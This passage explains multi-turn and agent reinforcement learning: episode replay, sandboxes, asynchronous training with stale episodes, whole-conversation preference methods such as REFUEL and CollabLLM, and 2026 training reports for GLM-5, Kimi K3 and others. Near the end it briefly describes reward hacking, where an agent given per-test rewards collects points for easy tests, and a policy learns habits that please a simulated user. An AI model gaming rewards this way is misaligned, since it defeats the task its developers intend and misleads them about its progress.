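Restarting from a partial response is easy with text, but an agent's environment may not allow a restart from the middle of an episode. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* gets back to a mid-episode state by restarting the environment and replaying every earlier action. If each command takes 10 seconds, replaying the 39 commands before turn 40 takes six and a half minutes, and the method works only if the replay produces the same results. On a live website, a purchase or a sent message may be impossible to undo, so developers train on simulated shops and copies of software projects.

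These copies usually run in sandboxes, isolated computers where an agent can't damage anything outside. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the Chinese company Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes in the agent training for Kimi K3, its model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes RL on episodes of up to a million tokens, with unfinished episodes and sandbox states kept. Because the sandbox state is kept, a long episode doesn't have to be replayed from the beginning after an interruption.

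Episodes also differ greatly in length. If one repair takes two minutes and another takes two hours, a system that waits for the whole batch leaves most of its processors idle. GLM-5's developers therefore let some processors generate episodes continuously while others update the weights. A long episode can then begin under one version of the policy and end under a later one, so its early actions may no longer be typical of the model being trained.

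To handle this, they leave a token out of the update if its probability has changed too much since the model generated it, and they discard a whole episode if it began too many model versions ago. Discarding old episodes keeps training stable, but it removes slow episodes more often than fast ones, and slow episodes are probably more common on hard tasks.

A sandbox can also crash for reasons unrelated to the model. A reward of 0 would then discourage actions that may have been correct, so GLM-5's developers exclude such episodes. If more than half of a group remains, they replace the excluded episodes with copies of the remaining ones. Otherwise, they drop the whole group. For example, if three of eight attempts crash, training continues with the other five episodes and three copies.

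### Preferences over whole conversations

A conversation also has state transitions, because the user's next message depends on the model's last one. Lambert notes that developers can model multi-turn RLHF with a longer horizon than the usual single step.

Judging each reply separately can reward the wrong one. Suppose a user writes that a program is too slow. One model lists ten general tips, and another asks which part is slow. A rater who compares only these two replies may prefer the tips because they look more helpful. If the rater reads both conversations to the end, they may see that the question led to a solution in the next message and the tips didn't solve the problem.

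In 2024, Shani and colleagues developed RL methods that learn from preferences between two complete conversations. In their main test, one model played a teacher explaining a topic to a student, played by another model. Their method outperformed versions of RLHF that used preferences about single turns. In a second environment, where the true reward was known, it did about as well as RL with that reward, using only preferences between conversations. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that the method converges to a policy whose conversations no other policy can beat on average.

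Ordinary RLHF can include earlier turns in the prompt, but another model often wrote those turns. The policy may then learn to continue good conversations without learning to recover from its own mistakes. REFUEL instead trains on conversations that the current policy has produced with a simulated user. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained this way did better in long conversations than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

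CollabLLM (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and rating the outcome, so a question can be rewarded for the answers it leads to. In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%. A study with people is stronger evidence than a test with simulated users, because a policy can learn habits that score well with the simulator but annoy people.

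Simulated users are nevertheless hard to avoid in training. A person can't restart a conversation from its third message without remembering the first attempt. Comparing whole conversations also takes longer than comparing single replies, and each comparison still gives at most one bit of information, however many turns the conversations have.

### Training reports from 2026

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) presented the move from imitating text to acting in complex environments as a major shift in the field. Model reports from 2026 treat training over many turns as normal.

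GLM-5 goes through three stages of RL in a row. The first covers reasoning, mostly in single responses but also with tools. The second trains the model as an agent on software, command-line and search tasks. The third improves general conversation, using rules, reward models and language-model judges. This third stage is close to RLHF, so agent training adds to the older methods rather than replacing them. A final round of on-policy distillation restores skills that the model lost during the earlier stages.

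Other developers use on-policy distillation to merge separate specialists, some of which are agents. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists for a programming model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, covering areas such as software repair, command-line work and web search. Kuaishou's infrastructure runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes RL with verifiable rewards on science and maths tasks, followed by specialists such as a coding agent and an office-work agent. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 combines nine specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one for agent and reasoning tasks and one for alignment.

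These reports describe what developers do, but they don't isolate how much agent training contributes, because the models also differ in size, data and nearly everything else.

As in single-turn training, the policy starts from a pretrained model, usually after some supervised fine-tuning. Beam's training uses a short supervised phase to teach the format of tool calls and some reasoning, then relies on large-scale RL. Without such a start, an agent would have to produce valid commands by chance before it could learn which ones to use.

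In most of these systems, the reward still comes once, at the end. Zhang and colleagues' definition allows extra rewards for progress along the way, and a developer could give a reward of 0.1 for each test that passes. But an agent might then learn to collect points for easy tests, like the bicycle that earned bonuses without reaching its goal. A single final reward avoids this but slows learning, and it gives no signal when every attempt fails. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) therefore excludes tasks that the agent always fails, along with those it always solves. GLM-5's developers remove search questions that a model without tools can answer in at least one of eight attempts, because such questions don't require a search.

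An agent also has to generalise across harnesses, which single responses hardly require. It may understand a task and still fail because a new harness expects commands in another format. *Learning What vs. Learning How* compares models that learned from examples in one harness with models that learned from three. With 108 examples in total, the mixed set had only 36 from each harness. When the training sets were the same size, the models trained on three harnesses could come close to or exceed a single-harness model on its own harness, and they did much better on the others. These models learned by distillation, so the result doesn't show that RL alone would transfer as well.
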